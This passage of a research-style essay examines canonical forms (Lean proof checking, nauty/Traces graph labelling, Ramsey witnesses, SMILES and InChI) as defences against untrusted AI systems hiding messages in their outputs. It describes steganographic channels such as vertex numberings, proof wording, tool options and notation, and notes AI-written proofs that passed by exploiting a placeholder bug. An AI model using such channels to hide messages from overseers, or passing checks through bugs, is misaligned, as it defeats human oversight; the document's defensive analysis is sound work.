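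The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for malicious proofs than for honest ones, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) asked for clearer rules on what counts as a proof. Another participant recalled that some published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid because they exploited a bug that silently filled a gap with Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Listing the axioms behind each theorem would have revealed the placeholder.

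The strictest tool that the manual recommends is *Comparator*. The receiver writes the theorem in a challenge file, and the untrusted author supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. The program then does the following:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, so that code in the solution cannot tamper with the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the results and checks that every definition used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution.
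3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
4. It replays the proof through the kernel and, if the receiver wishes, through a second, independently written kernel.

The receiver still has to trust the sandbox, at least one kernel and the challenge file. The file is the hardest to trust, because no program can confirm that a formal statement means what a mathematician intended. Aryal reports on an October 2026 preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's announced proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper requires four additional derivatives, but the formal result cited for it uses five. The three did not claim that the written proof was wrong. Rute suggests preparing challenge files for open problems in advance so that everyone has the same target, though he warns that the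 files may contain mistakes.

A challenge can ask the author for an object as well as a proof, which gives back much of the freedom that a fixed statement removes. One of Comparator's examples asks for a number greater than 37. The solution gives 38, but any number above 37 would pass, so the author could encode a message in the number. In another example, the author has to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and can define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the two are equivalent. Comparator's documentation therefore requires a further check, perhaps by a person, whenever the author supplies a definition.

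### Keep the proof, shorten it or throw it away

After a proof passes, the receiver can keep it as written. This preserves anything a reader might learn from it and any lemmas others could reuse. It also preserves the author's choices of names, order and unnecessary claims, which don't affect whether the kernel accepts the proof. An untrusted system could hide a message in any of these choices.

Current AI-written proofs are also harder to reuse than human ones. Asher and Pellegrino found that four AI-written libraries have 0.81 to 3.22 claims proved inside each theorem, where other proofs cannot cite them, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in three human-written libraries. In the AI-written libraries, 14 to 37% of declarations are private, so other files cannot use them, compared with 1 to 4% in the human-written ones. The difference in claims per theorem is partly due to the libraries' purpose,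 since Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has 0.89. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose does not seem to explain the difference in private declarations. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib and 26% in human research projects.

The second policy is to rewrite the proof. Full normalization would remove useful claims along with useless ones, and readers often need the intermediate claims to follow the argument. Aryal describes a gentler rule that keeps a claim only if it saves space. If a proof uses a claim u times and the argument for it has size s, the claim stays when (u − 1)·s > u + 1. A claim used once is always removed, and one used twice stays if its argument has more than three steps. A receiver could apply this rule mechanically, but the result would still depend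 on which argument the author chose.

AI systems can shorten proofs much further. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to propose many shorter versions of a proof, uses Lean to discard the invalid ones, keeps the shortest and repeats. The average length fell from 334 to 75 tokens (roughly, words and symbols) on a set of competition problems and from 1,468 to 811 on a harder set. paulfchristiano's proposal would require showing that the final proof is the shortest, which this method cannot do. The receiver must also trust the shortening model not to pass on a message through its choices.

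Shorter proofs are not always easier to use. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) does nearly the opposite of shortening and splits AI-written proofs into separate lemmas, on the grounds that length is easy to measure but readability and reusability are not. Neither shortening a proof nor splitting it repairs a bad definition. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of an AI-written formalization, found that the overall proof had the right structure but the definitions were the weakest part. One definition covered only a special case of a construction that later work may need in its general form.

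The third policy is to discard the proof and keep only the verdict. If the receiver fixes the statement and hides how long the system took, the system can choose only whether to supply a valid proof, which conveys at most one bit. Readers can still use the theorem, because later proofs depend only on its statement. But they lose the explanation, any lemmas proved along the way, and the chance to recheck the proof if someone finds a bug in the kernel.

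When a proof comes from an untrusted system, a reasonable compromise is to publish the statement and verdict but store the proof where only checking programs can read it. New kernels could then replay it, but only while the old version of Lean still runs or if someone updates the proof. When Aryal moved existing collections to a common version of Lean, 20% of the theorems in one AI-written project and 67% in a small set of Olympiad solutions no longer compiled. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal proofs, assigns such repairs to AI agents. Agents repairing an untrusted system's proofs would have to read them, which would expose the agents to any message the proofs contain.

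## Canonical graph labelling in nauty and Traces

Putting a proof into a standard form can destroy the lemmas that made it readable. Standardizing a graph is less likely to lose anything useful, because it changes only how the points are numbered, and the numbering usually carries no information. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each connect two of them. It can represent who knows whom, or which computers are directly linked. A program that stores a graph has to number the vertices, and any numbering will do, so two files can look quite different and still describe the same graph.

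An isomorphism between two graphs is a one-to-one matching of their vertices such that two vertices share an edge in one graph exactly when their partners share an edge in the other. An automorphism, or symmetry, is an isomorphism from a graph to itself. A canonical labelling numbers a graph's vertices by a fixed rule so that isomorphic graphs become identical when renumbered. The renumbered graph is the canonical form.

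A graph with n vertices has n! numberings, but numberings that differ only by a symmetry (an automorphism) produce the same list of edges. The number of different labelled copies is therefore n! divided by the number of automorphisms. For example, if five people sit at a round table and each knows only their two neighbours, the graph of who knows whom has 120 numberings and 10 symmetries (five rotations and five reflections). It therefore has 12 labelled copies, all with the same canonical form.

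Every graph has a canonical form, because a program could try all n! numberings of its vertices and keep the one whose edge list comes first in alphabetical order. This rule is a bad choice even with a cleverer search. Suppose the program encodes the edges as a string by taking each vertex in turn and writing 1 for each earlier vertex it is joined to and 0 for each one it isn't. The alphabetically first string starts with as many 0s as possible, so its first vertices form the largest possible set with no edges between them. Finding such a set is as hard as finding the largest set of vertices that are all joined to each other, so practical programs use a less natural rule that is quicker to compute.

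### The algorithm on a small graph

The best-known of these programs is nauty, which Brendan McKay first wrote in the 1970s. Its package now also includes Adolfo Piperno's Traces. *Practical graph isomorphism, II* (McKay and Piperno, 2013) describes a general scheme that covers both programs and most of their competitors. A graph of who knows whom at a party of eight can illustrate the scheme. The host, A, knows everyone. B, C and D all know one another. E, F, G and H sit round a table in that order, and each knows the two neighbours. No other pairs know each other. This graph has 48 symmetries, because the trio can be rearranged in 6 ways and the table in 8, so it has 8!/48 = 840 labelled copies.

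**Colour refinement.** The program starts by giving all vertices the same colour. It then splits each colour class by how many neighbours its members have in a given class, and repeats this until no class splits. The result is an equitable colouring, in which any two vertices of the same colour have the same number of neighbours of each colour. At the party, A knows seven people and the others know three each, so A gets a separate colour. The remaining seven each know A and two others among the seven, so refinement stops.

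The classes are ordered, and this order becomes the numbering. In this example, when a class splits, the pieces with fewer neighbours in the class that split them go first, and the program uses every new piece except the largest for further splitting. Any such rule works if it is label-invariant, meaning that renumbering the input only renumbers the output in the same way. A rule like "put the vertex with the lowest number first" would fail because the result would depend on how the input was numbered.

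**Individualization.** When refinement stops too early, the program picks a class with more than one member and gives one of its vertices a new colour of its own, placed just before the rest of the class. It then refines again. There is no label-invariant way to prefer one vertex in the class, so in principle the program has to try them all:

| Vertex given its own colour | Colour classes in order | Sizes |
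|---|---|---|
| none | BCDEFGH, A | 7, 1 |
| B (C and D are similar) | B, EFGH, CD, A | 1, 4, 2, 1 |
| E (F, G and H are similar) | E, BCD, G, FH, A | 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 |

In the last row, the first split separates F and H, who know E, from the other four. G knows both F and H while B, C and D know neither, so G then splits off.

**The search tree.** These attempts form a tree. The root has seven branches, one for each member of the large class, and each branch divides again until every vertex has its own colour. A point where this happens is a leaf, and its colours number all the vertices. If the first class with more than one member is always chosen, one path from the root goes through B, E, F and C, and ends with the order B, E, G, F, H, C, D, A. Numbering the vertices 1 to 8 in that order gives the edges 1–6, 1–7, 2–4, 2–5, 3–4, 3–5 and 6–7, and an edge from 8 to every other vertex. The whole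 tree has 96 leaves.

**The best leaf.** The program gives each point in the tree a value that does not depend on the numbering, and keeps the leaves with the greatest value. Here the sizes of the colour classes can serve as this value. In dictionary order, 1, 4, 2, 1 comes after 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, so the program keeps the branches for B, C and D and drops those for E, F, G and H. All 48 leaves under B, C and D give the edge list above, which is therefore the canonical form. In general, leaves with the same sizes can give different edge lists, and the program then takes the greatest list.

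The program prunes the search tree and visits only five of the 96 leaves. Working depth-first, it reaches the leaf above and then tries D in place of C. The new leaf gives the same edge list, so swapping C and D must be a symmetry. A third leaf shows that F and H can be swapped, and a fourth shows that E and F can be swapped if G and H are swapped too. Together, these last two symmetries can map E to F, G or H, so the branches under B that begin with G and H can only repeat earlier results, and the program skips them. A fifth leaf shows that B and C can be swapped. Since C and D can also be swapped, the program skips D's branch at the top level. When it reaches E at the top level, the class sizes rule out that branch, and symmetry rules out the branches for F, G and H.

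McKay and Piperno prove that these two kinds of pruning, by value and by symmetry, always leave at least one best leaf. Both are necessary in practice. If a graph has n vertices and every pair has an edge, refinement cannot distinguish the vertices, and without pruning by symmetry the tree would have n! equivalent leaves.

### How Traces differs from nauty

nauty and Traces differ mainly in the order in which they search the tree. nauty searches depth-first, as in the example, so it may spend time below a branch that later turns out to be inferior. Traces searches level by level, computing the points on each level and expanding only those with the greatest value, so it never has to go back.

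A level-by-level search reaches the leaves last, which is a drawback because programs mostly find symmetries by comparing leaves. Traces therefore also follows a single random path down to a leaf from each node it keeps, and uses the symmetries it finds to prune the upper levels. McKay and Piperno report that random paths tend to uncover more of the symmetry early on than systematic ones.

Traces also compares branches while it is still refining them. Its value for each point is a record of the sizes and positions of the classes in the order in which refinement created them. The program is named after this record, which is called a trace. For B and for E at the party, the first split produces pieces of four and two. The piece of four then splits again for E but not for B, so the program can abandon E's branch without finishing the refinement. For many difficult families of graphs, it completes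 only a fraction of the refinements it starts.

The two programs also differ in which class they split. nauty normally splits the first class with more than one member, or the one with the most informative connections to other classes. Traces tends to split large classes, which usually makes the tree shallower.

McKay and Piperno timed nauty 2.5 and Traces 2.0 against Bliss, saucy and conauto on a laptop with a 2.66 GHz processor. They randomly renumbered all the test graphs first, because running time can depend strongly on the input numbering. nauty was generally fastest on small graphs and on some of the easier families, and they still recommend it for processing small graphs in bulk. Traces was fastest on most of the difficult families, sometimes by a very large margin. The exceptions were graphs made of several parts that overlap little or not at all, for which Bliss and conauto had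 special code. The versions tested date from 2012, and McKay and Piperno, who developed nauty and Traces, chose the test graphs themselves, though they tried to include graphs that were hard for each program.

### How hard the problem can get

Computing canonical forms is at least as hard as testing isomorphism, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either task on all graphs. Isomorphism is probably not NP-complete, because if it were, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Polynomial methods exist for many special classes, such as graphs in which each vertex has a bounded number of neighbours, but McKay and Piperno consider most of these methods unlikely to be useful in practice. The few exceptions include methods for trees and for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges.

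Canonical labelling is easy for typical graphs. László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow showed in 1980 that a very simple form of refinement distinguishes all the vertices of almost every large random graph. The difficult cases are highly regular graphs in which refinement cannot separate any vertices and there are too few symmetries to prune much of the search.

In 2018 Daniel Neuen and Pascal Schweitzer constructed a family of graphs on which every individualization-refinement algorithm needs exponential time. The result holds whichever class the algorithm splits, for considerably stronger kinds of refinement, and even if the algorithm is given all the symmetries in advance. Earlier bad examples were slow only for one particular way of choosing the class. nauty and Traces both use individualization and refinement, so no adjustment of their settings can make them fast on every graph.

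Other methods have better worst-case guarantees. In 2015 Babai announced an isomorphism test that runs in quasipolynomial time, at most n to the power (log n)^c steps for some constant c. This grows much more slowly than an exponential and improved on a bound of roughly e to the power √(n log n) that had stood since 1983. In 2019 he extended the method to canonical forms. The result matters for theory, but working programs still use individualization and refinement because it is very fast on the graphs that arise in practice.

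Because of the exponential lower bound, anyone who receives graphs from an untrusted producer needs a time limit on labelling them, just as they would for formulas.

### One canonical form per tool

Two tools that compute canonical forms can give different results for the same graph. On the nauty mailing list, lczhangmath (2024) asked in *What are the differences between using and not using the -t option* whether labelg, a program in the nauty package, still gives canonical output without -t, the option that selects Traces. The user had assumed that a canonical labelling is always unique. McKay replied that labelg always makes a canonical labelling, but that 'what "canonical" means depends on the options', and listed six options that change it. Anyone comparing graphs has to use the same options for all of them.

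Gordon Royle, another mathematician, added an example in the same thread. The Petersen graph has ten vertices with three edges each. It has 120 symmetries, so it has 30,240 labelled copies. He ran it through nauty, Traces, Bliss and the algorithm built into the mathematics system SageMath, and got four different labelled graphs. Any one program, though, would turn all 30,240 copies into the same labelled graph.

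An option can do this in the party example. nauty lets the user add tests to the refinement, such as counting the triangles that each vertex belongs to. B, C and D belong to three triangles each and E, F, G and H to two, so this test separates the trio from the table at the start. If the smaller count goes first, the order becomes E, G, F, H, B, C, D, A, and the trio's numbers change from 1, 6 and 7 to 5, 6 and 7. Both results are correct canonical forms under their own rules.

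A producer who may choose the tool regains some freedom. Choosing among four tools that all give different labellings can encode two bits, and combinations of options add more. The receiver therefore has to fix the algorithm, version and options before seeing any graph. The version matters because a new release may break ties differently, and releases can have bugs. McKay and Piperno warn on the programs' download page, *nauty and Traces*, that version 2.9.0 introduced a serious bug in dreadnaut, one of the package's programs, and urge anyone who relies on it to upgrade.

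The receiver should also keep only the renumbered graph, because the numbering that leads to it is not unique if the graph has symmetries. In the party example, 48 different numberings give the same canonical form, so a producer who also sends the numbering can convey between five and six bits of information by choosing one of them.

### Proving that a labelling is canonical

A receiver who does not trust a complicated labelling program, or has no time to search a hard graph, could have the untrusted party do the search and send a certificate with the result.

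A checker can easily confirm that the new graph is isomorphic to the old one by comparing their edges under a vertex matching supplied by the producer. Showing that the new graph is the canonical form is harder, because the certificate has to account for every branch of the search tree that could have contained a better leaf.

Banković, Drecun and Marić (2021), in *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification*, worked out a format for such certificates. A certificate is a sequence of small steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from earlier ones. For the party, it would go roughly like this:

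1. It gives the colouring at the root, and the checker recounts neighbours to confirm that no class splits any further.
2. It gives the refined colourings for B and for E. The checker recomputes both, compares their values and rules out E's branch.
3. It gives symmetries that carry B to C and D, and E to its neighbours at the table. For each, the checker confirms that every edge lands on an edge, and rules out the branches that only repeat others.
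4. It continues in the same way from B down to a single leaf, and the checker compares that leaf's edge list with the claimed canonical form.

The checker does not have to search for symmetries or decide which branches look promising. Its code can be slow and simple because it carries out far fewer operations than the search did. The system was originally meant to show that two graphs are not isomorphic, so that proof assistants could confirm that a list of cases contains no duplicates.

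Banković and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the rules are sound, so a correct certificate cannot lead to a wrong canonical form. The proof does not cover the program that applies the rules, so the receiver still has to trust the checker's code, though it is much shorter than a labelling program. The certificates are also for a canonical form that Banković and colleagues defined themselves, with their own rules for ordering the classes and comparing branches. The certificates cannot show that a graph is the one nauty would return, so a receiver who wants to use them has to adopt this form.

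A certificate involves choices, such as which symmetries to cite and in what order to rule out branches. The checker should therefore not pass it on, just as a receiver discards proofs after checking them. On the graphs of Neuen and Schweitzer, the certificate would also be exponentially long, at least with this kind of proof.

### Ramsey graphs and the choice that remains

Ramsey numbers are a good test case because a single graph can prove a lower bound on one, and AI systems have begun to find such graphs. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either r mutual acquaintances or s mutual strangers. A graph with n vertices proves that R(r, s) is at least n + 1 if it has no r vertices that are all connected to each other and no s vertices with no connections among them. Such a graph is a witness for that bound, and a checker only has to look for the two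 forbidden groups.

Up to relabelling, the round table with five people is the only witness on five vertices for R(3, 3) = 6. R(4, 4) = 18 also has only one witness of the largest possible size. It has 17 people, numbered 0 to 16 in a circle, who know each other when they are 1, 2, 4 or 8 places apart. This graph has 136 symmetries, so it has 17!/136, or about 2.6 trillion, labelled copies. An untrusted system asked to supply this witness could hide 41 bits in the order of the vertices. Canonical labelling fixes that order, so the system can choose only whether to answer.

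Larger cases are less tidy. Radziszowski (1994), in *Small Ramsey Numbers*, a survey that its author last revised in April 2026, gives the number of non-isomorphic witnesses where anyone has counted them:

| Ramsey number | Vertices in the witness | Bits in the numbering | Non-isomorphic witnesses | Bits left after canonical labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(3, 3) = 6 | 5 | 3.6 | 1 | 0 |
| R(4, 4) = 18 | 17 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
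| R(4, 5) = 25 | 24 | up to 79 | 352,366 | 18.4 |
| R(5, 5) ≥ 43 | 42 | up to 170 | 656 known | at least 9.4 |

R(3, 8) has 477,142 witnesses of the largest size and R(3, 9) has only one, so the count does not always grow with the size of the problem.

Nobody has proved that the list of 656 graphs for R(5, 5) is complete, but the evidence is fairly strong. *R(5,5) ≤ 48* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2017) reports an unpublished computation by McKay and Paulette Lieby showing that any other 42-vertex witness would not share even a 37-vertex induced subgraph with any of the 656. If an AI system sent a 657th graph, it would therefore be a new discovery that the receiver would want to keep.

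A coarser equivalence relation removes one more bit. Exchanging acquaintances and strangers turns any witness for R(5, 5) into another witness. The two are never isomorphic, because 42 people form 861 pairs, and an odd number of pairs cannot divide equally into acquaintances and strangers. Treating the two as equivalent leaves 328 classes. The receiver could also accept only one designated graph from the list, but then it would have no reason to ask the system for that graph.

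A single graph can prove a lower bound but not an upper bound. *R(5,5) ≤ 46* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2024) shows that no 46-vertex witness exists. Angeltveit's computation took about 30 years of processor time. McKay repeated it with independent programs and deliberately different methods, which took another 50 years. An untrusted system that claimed such a result would have no witness to hide anything in, but the receiver would need a lot of computation to check the claim.

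### Witnesses found by AI systems

In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the best-scoring versions are kept. The programs searched for Ramsey witnesses and were scored mainly on the size of the largest valid graph they found. They improved the lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers. A 60-vertex graph raised the bound for R(3, 13) from 60 to 61, and the numbering of its vertices alone could hold up to 272 bits. For the two smallest cases, R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), AlphaEvolve did no searching and reproduced a graph from the language model's memory. Canonical labelling treats remembered and newly found graphs alike, so for R(3, 3) the source of the graph makes no difference.

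In October 2026 a single mathematician, Cremer, used an AI coding agent to improve two more lower bounds, raising R(6, 8) from 134 to 135 and R(8, 10) from 343 to 345 (Cremer 2026, *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*). Cremer set the objectives and suggested strategies, while OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote and ran the search code. For R(8, 10) the search started from a published 342-vertex witness, added a copy of one vertex, and then removed the 10,146 forbidden groups this created in about half an hour. Two independently written programs and an established third one each confirmed in a few seconds that no forbidden groups remained.

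Cremer also comes closest so far to directly measuring the choice that remains. Before reaching 344 vertices, he had four witnesses on 343 vertices. Three came from separate ChatGPT sessions with GPT-6 Pro, each given the prompt "Improve the Ramsey lower bound for R(8, 10)". No two of the four graphs are isomorphic. Two have the same number of acquainted pairs but differ in how many acquaintances individual vertices have, and the other two each have a different number of acquainted pairs.

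Canonical labelling would remove any information hidden in the choice of labels for each of these graphs. That could be a lot, since a 343-vertex graph without symmetries has 343! labelled copies, enough to encode about 2,400 bits, or a message of 300 characters. The three sessions' outputs would still differ, because the graphs themselves are different. Three sessions with one prompt are too few to estimate how many graphs such a system can find, and ordinary randomness is enough to explain the variation without any intention. But an untrusted system could have chosen one of the three on purpose, and no check on the graph would reveal that.

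Recomputing the answer would not settle the matter either. Cremer kept the commands, random seeds and source code for the saved stages of the coding agent's search, but exact reruns are not guaranteed, because time limits ended many runs and the programs did not save their full internal state. The agent also made many decisions about which stages to continue from.

A receiver could reduce the remaining choice with a further rule. A trusted program puts the witness into canonical form, goes through the pairs of strangers in order, makes each pair acquainted if this creates no forbidden group, and then computes the canonical form again. This erases any message that depends on pairs the producer could have set either way. The rule is only a normalizer, because witnesses that differ in more than these pairs still give different results.

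The receiver should search for forbidden groups in the final graph, not the one the system sent, so that a canonicalizer bug that damaged the graph would show up as a failed check.

Cremer published SHA-256 hashes of the files, short fingerprints that change if any byte changes. They identify each file but not the graph in it, since renumbering the vertices gives the same graph a new hash. Anyone with the graph, in any numbering, could compute the same hash from its canonical form, provided the publisher also names the program, version and options that produced that form.

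## Canonical names for molecules, including AI-generated ones

A molecule can be treated as a graph with atoms as vertices and chemical bonds as edges, so looking up a compound by computer involves the labelling problem. Chemists must also decide when two different graphs describe the same substance, a question that hardly arises for Ramsey graphs.

SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System) is the most widely used way to write a molecule as a line of text. David Weininger devised it in 1986 at a US government environmental laboratory. Each atom appears as its element symbol, and atoms written next to each other are bonded. Parentheses enclose a branch, an equals sign marks a double bond, and a pair of matching digits joins two atoms to close a ring. SMILES usually omits hydrogens, because the reader can work them out from the number of bonds each atom normally forms.

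Ethanol is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen. Its SMILES string is CCO if you start from the end carbon, OCC if you start from the oxygen, and C(O)C if you start from the middle carbon. O'Boyle (2012), in *Towards a Universal SMILES representation*, lists stranger valid strings, such as C1.C12.O2, where ring digits join three atoms written separately.

### How a program chooses one string

A program first ranks the atoms by properties that don't depend on the order of the input, then breaks any ties, and finally walks through the molecule in an order fixed by the ranks. Heller, McNaught and colleagues (2015), in *InChI, the IUPAC International Chemical Identifier*, work through the ranking for 2-chlorobutane, a chain of four carbons with a chlorine on the second. The first ranking uses the element and the number of neighbours, and tied atoms get the same rank. The second also uses the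 neighbours' ranks:

| Atom | Element and neighbours | First rank | Ranks of neighbours | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon far from the chlorine | carbon, 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon beside it | carbon, 2 | 3 | 2, 4 | 3 |
| Carbon that holds the chlorine | carbon, 3 | 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 4 |
| End carbon near the chlorine | carbon, 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Chlorine | chlorine, 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Under O'Boyle's rules, the walk starts at the lowest-ranked atom. At a fork, it takes multiple bonds first, then lower-ranked atoms. Here it visits atoms 1, 3 and 4, takes atom 2 as a branch and ends at the chlorine, which gives CCC(C)Cl.

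If atoms remain tied, the program searches through the possible ways to break the tie, as nauty does. Molecules are usually easy cases because their atoms have few neighbours and belong to different elements.

### Different toolkits, different strings

Weininger and his colleagues published a method for canonical SMILES, but it left out stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space. Their company then sold a complete version without publishing the algorithm. According to O'Boyle, other developers wrote their own algorithms, all of which differed. For caffeine, the free toolkit RDKit writes Cn1c(=O)c2c(ncn2C)n(C)c1=O, while PubChem, a public database that uses OpenEye's commercial toolkit, lists the equally valid CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C.

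The two strings visit the atoms in different orders. RDKit also uses lower-case letters for aromatic rings, whose electrons are spread around the ring, while PubChem writes alternating single and double bonds. Toolkits also have different rules for which rings are aromatic, so their results can differ in chemistry as well as notation. As with graph labelling, the receiver has to fix the program, version and options in advance.

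The choice of notation can unintentionally carry information. In *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation*, Kikuchi, Yoshikai and colleagues (2025) compared the strings supplied with six benchmark datasets to RDKit's strings for the same molecules and found that 58.7% of 22,776 pairs differed. One of the datasets, ClinTox, labels drugs by whether they failed clinical trials because of toxicity. In 96 of its records, the supplied string represented aromatic rings with alternating single and double bonds where RDKit used lower-case letters, and all 96 were labelled toxic.

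A score based on that difference alone, with no information about the molecule, ranked a toxic drug above a non-toxic one about 89% of the time in the test set, counting ties as half. A trained model relied partly on the same cue. When Kikuchi and colleagues rewrote only those strings in the test set, the model's result on the same measure fell from 97% to 66%. Most likely, the toxic and non-toxic drugs came from sources that wrote their strings differently. An untrusted system could create such a pattern on purpose.

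### InChI and its layers

The International Chemical Identifier (InChI) avoids disagreement between toolkits by having a single free implementation, which most toolkits include. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began the project in 2000. In 2009 its developers introduced the standard InChI, which fixes the options that affect how much detail the string records.

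The program first normalizes the drawing, for example by rewriting groups that chemists draw in several ways. It then numbers the atoms with a modified version of McKay's algorithm, and finally writes the string. One of the two mirror-image forms of 2-chlorobutane has this standard InChI:

InChI=1S/C4H9Cl/c1-3-4(2)5/h4H,3H2,1-2H3/t4-/m1/s1

Each slash begins a new layer:

| Layer | What it records | In the standard InChI? |
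|---|---|---|
| Formula | How many atoms of each element | Yes |
| /c | Which atoms other than hydrogen share a bond | Yes |
| /h | Where the hydrogens are, with mobile ones assigned to groups of atoms | Yes |
| /q, /p | Charge, and protons added or removed to reach a neutral structure | Yes |
| /b | Arrangement around double bonds | Yes |
| /t, /m, /s | Handedness | Yes |
| /i | Isotopes | Yes |
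| /f | Exact positions of mobile hydrogens | No |
| /r | Bonds to metal atoms | No |

The numbers in the /c layer of the example are the ranks from the earlier table. InChI does not record whether a bond is single or double, so two drawings of the same ring with the double bonds in different places get the same string.

### Deciding which molecules are the same

Each InChI layer records a kind of difference between molecules, so leaving one out makes the equivalence relation coarser. Tautomers are forms of a molecule that turn into each other when a hydrogen moves from one atom to another. For guanine, one of the bases in DNA, the standard InChI records only that six atoms share four hydrogens, so its tautomers get the same string. Adding the /f layer gives them different strings.

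Neither giving two tautomers the same name nor giving them different names suits everyone. Goodman, Pletnev and colleagues (2021), in *InChI version 1.06*, point out that two tautomers may be impossible to separate in a bottle, although the difference between them can matter for understanding a reaction. The standard InChI merges some pairs of tautomers and separates others, because it misses some classes of tautomers.

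The amino acid lysine has a neutral form and a form with a positive charge at one end and a negative charge at the other. These forms also share a standard InChI, because moving a proton within the molecule changes neither the skeleton nor the total number of protons.

The standard InChI can give different metal compounds the same identifier. It breaks every bond to a metal atom, because chemists draw such bonds in many ways. Cisplatin, a cancer drug, has a platinum atom bonded to two chlorines and two ammonia groups, with the chlorines side by side. Transplatin, which is not a useful drug, has the chlorines on opposite sides. Without the bonds to platinum, both compounds have the same parts, so they get the same standard InChI.

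A looser rule can fail to be an equivalence relation when records omit a molecule's handedness, as many do. Carvone smells of caraway in one mirror-image form and of spearmint in the other, so a perfumer needs to distinguish them. If a record with no handedness counted as the same as either form, the two forms would also have to count as the same as each other. InChI avoids this by giving the left-handed, right-handed and unspecified versions three different strings.

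Whoever runs the InChI program can choose the SNon option, which ignores stereochemistry, and the result is still marked as a standard InChI. A sender could therefore supply two different standard strings for the same molecule. The receiver should compute the InChI from the structure and discard the program's optional auxiliary line, because it records the original numbering of the atoms.

### How often the identifiers fail

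O'Boyle tested canonical SMILES on 1,142,974 compounds from ChEMBL, a database of biologically active molecules. He wrote each compound in ten random atom orders and checked whether Open Babel, a free toolkit, returned the same string every time. Open Babel's own method failed on 187 compounds. Universal SMILES, O'Boyle's method based on InChI's numbering, failed on 2,435, mostly because Open Babel and the InChI software disagreed about where stereochemistry was possible.

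Goodman and colleagues ran a similar test of InChI version 1.06 on 111,476,790 PubChem molecules, numbering the atoms of each in 16 random orders. For 547 molecules, the order of the atoms changed the string. For another 6,524, the string differed from the one version 1.05 produced. The test found no two different molecules with the same string, apart from those that differ only in the positions of certain hydrogens, which the standard is meant to treat as the same molecule.

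These rates are tiny, but they come from molecules that chemists had already put in a database. A producer who wanted a choice of strings could pick one of the 547, which the developers list in a file that comes with the software. The receiver can repeat the test on every molecule and reject any that gives more than one string. Ten random numberings exposed all but 11 of the 547.

Databases often use the InChIKey, a 27-character hash of the InChI. Its first block encodes the skeleton in 65 bits, and its second encodes details such as stereochemistry in 37 bits. Heller and colleagues give a 1.3% chance of an accidental collision between first blocks in a database of a billion compounds, and they knew of two reported collisions. In *InChIKey collision resistance*, Pletnev, Erin and colleagues (2012) found that collisions in practice match the theory.

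Collisions can also be produced deliberately. Someone who hashes about six billion skeletons can expect to find two with the same first block, and all molecules with no details beyond the skeleton share the same second block. A receiver dealing with an untrusted party should therefore compare full InChIs.

### Counting the molecules an AI model generates

Chemists already canonicalize the output of AI models that propose new molecules. Many of these models are language models trained on SMILES strings. After a model generates a batch, a program discards the strings that don't describe a possible molecule, canonicalizes the rest, removes duplicates and compares what remains with the training data. *GuacaMol* (2018), an early benchmark, penalized models for generating the same molecule repeatedly. Researchers now report at least the shares of valid, unique and novel molecules, according to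 *From In Silico to In Vitro* (2025).

Ho, Lee and Tsai (2025), in *A Foundation Chemical Language Model for Comprehensive Fragment-Based Drug Discovery*, give the full counts for a large run. They trained a small language model on 62 million fragments, molecules with 8 to 16 atoms other than hydrogen that chemists use as starting points for drugs. The fragments came from ZINC, a database of purchasable compounds. Ho and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the training strings but did not canonicalize them, since they wanted to keep the variety of notation. They then generated as many strings as there were training fragments and used RDKit to check and canonicalize them:

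| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Strings generated | 62,015,589 |
| Valid strings | 61,951,924 |
| Distinct strings before canonicalization | 42,742,090 |
| Distinct molecules after canonicalization | 42,597,827 |
| Of these, in the training data | 33,210,363 |
| Of these, new | 9,387,465 |

About 19.2 million valid strings were exact repeats of others, and canonicalization removed only another 144,263 duplicates. The training strings probably already followed one convention, which the model learned. This model varied its notation very little, but a system trying to send a message could vary it far more.

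The new fragments make up 22% of the distinct molecules. Ho and colleagues also report that 46.39% of everything generated was new, but the 9.4 million new fragments are only 15% of the 62 million generated. Their figure matches what you get by subtracting the 33.2 million known fragments from all valid strings, which counts millions of repeats as new. The fragments are new only relative to ZINC. The model also does not explicitly handle stereochemistry, so the count gives little information about mirror-image forms.

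Comparing models by uniqueness requires care because the scores can depend on batch size. Özcelik and Grisoni (2025), in *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery*, generated about a billion molecules with three types of model. The share of distinct molecules fell as the batch grew from 100 to a million, and the ranking of the models could also change. In *Beyond Affinity* (2026), 14 of 15 models generated only valid molecules, but just 9% of the molecules from one of those 14 were distinct.

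Novelty is easy to fake with trivial changes to known molecules. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding a carbon atom to known molecules achieved near-perfect scores without giving useful candidates. Canonicalization cannot catch this, because a molecule with an extra carbon is a different molecule.

### The choice of molecule

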